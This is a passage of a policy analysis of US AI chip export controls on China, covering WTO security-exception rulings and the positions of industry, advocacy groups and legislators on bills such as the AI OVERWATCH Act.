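In the closest precedent, from 1949, the GATT's members voted 17 to 1 to reject Czechoslovakia's complaint about American export licensing. The United States has long maintained that each country judges its own security needs and that the WTO cannot review that judgment.

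Since 2019, WTO panels have reached different results when governments defended their measures on security grounds. In 2019, a panel reviewing Russian limits on Ukrainian goods in transit held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. Russia could then judge what was necessary, provided that it acted in good faith and its measures had a plausible connection to the emergency. The panel ruled for Russia, but added that a country must explain its security interests in more detail when the emergency is further from armed conflict. In 2020, another panel applied the same approach to Saudi Arabia's dispute with Qatar. It accepted some Saudi measures, but found no plausible connection between the dispute and Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute broadcast piracy.

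The United States lost several WTO cases in December 2022 over its steel and aluminium tariffs and its labelling rules for goods from Hong Kong. The Hong Kong panel interpreted "emergency" to mean something close to a breakdown in relations between countries. Washington appealed, but the WTO's Appellate Body has not had enough members to hear a case since 2019, so the rulings never became binding. China's chip complaint did not reach a ruling. China requested consultations, the first stage of a dispute, but did not ask for a panel in the next two years.

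Breadth probably weakens the legal defence, though how much depends on which part of the exception the United States uses. A control on goods for military buyers fits the clause on military supply well, but a threshold that covers every data-centre chip for every Chinese buyer also covers chips for hospitals and online shops. Washington's best reply is that the narrower approach failed. Before October 2022, the United States blocked sales of advanced chips to Chinese military customers but allowed them to civilian companies. A 2022 CSET study, which Allen and Goldston cite, found that American firms had designed most of the advanced chips the Chinese military bought.

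Under the emergency clause, the first question is how bad relations are, which does not depend on the breadth of the rule. In a 2023 speech, Sullivan said that the United States was not cutting off trade and that trade with China had reached a record, which seems to weaken the case that relations have broken down. Breadth matters at the next step, because a limit on chips in Portugal is harder to connect to an emergency involving China than a limit on chips in Shanghai.

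Bargaining over controls may weaken the case for them more than breadth does. Khawam describes the reversals on the H20 and H200 as a departure from the long-standing American position that security controls are not negotiable. The government had also tried to collect money on sales of both chips. A panel judging good faith would want to know why a dangerous export became acceptable once the seller paid.

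### Who wants breadth in Washington?

American security groups generally want a strict performance threshold for China and easier exports to allies. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), by the advocacy group FDD Action, endorses the bill that would write chip limits into law. It cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The January 2026 rule would probably allow less than a third of that number.

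Chipmakers want fewer limits on what they can sell. Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. Nvidia and the White House also lobbied against the earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China. The Senate passed that measure, but Khawam reports that negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill in 2025. Before the AI boom, the think tank ITIF urged the government in *How Stringent Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Would Harm the U.S. Economy* (2019) to target specific military technologies as narrowly as possible. It estimated that broad controls could cost American firms $14.1 billion to $56.3 billion in exports over five years.

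Cloud companies have different interests, because they buy chips and build data centres abroad. Microsoft urged the Trump administration in February 2025 to drop the Diffusion Rule's limits on the middle group of countries. That November, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Microsoft and Amazon supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers like them priority. The AI OVERWATCH Act would exempt qualifying American cloud companies from some licences outside the restricted countries. These companies can therefore support controls that cover many products but oppose extending them to many countries.

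Some AI developers go further. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In 2025 Anthropic supported the Diffusion Rule and asked BIS to reduce the computing power that buyers in the middle group could get without a licence. Khawam points out that AI developers compete with Chinese firms that would benefit from American chips, so they have a commercial reason for this position, just as Nvidia does for the opposite one.

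In *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, Hoefer (2025), a Washington lobbyist on technology policy, proposes narrower controls that concentrate on dangerous uses, such as military and surveillance systems, and leave medicine and climate science freer. He thinks the Entity List often fails to distinguish dangerous organisations from legitimate ones. Many people would find his principle easy to accept, but it is difficult to apply to a chip that can run both medical models and surveillance systems.

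Legislators have strongly supported restricting China in recorded votes. The House committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act despite criticism from David Sacks, and three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the Senate version. Some of the opposition had little to do with the breadth of the controls. Sacks endorsed a social media post that called the bill an assault on the president's authority, and several conservative commentators claimed it would give Democrats power over chip sales.

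In 2026, members of both parties backed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which relies on performance thresholds, and the MATCH Act, which relies mainly on a list of machines. Legislators apparently found either design acceptable when the target was China, although a vote on a whole bill is weak evidence about any one feature of it.
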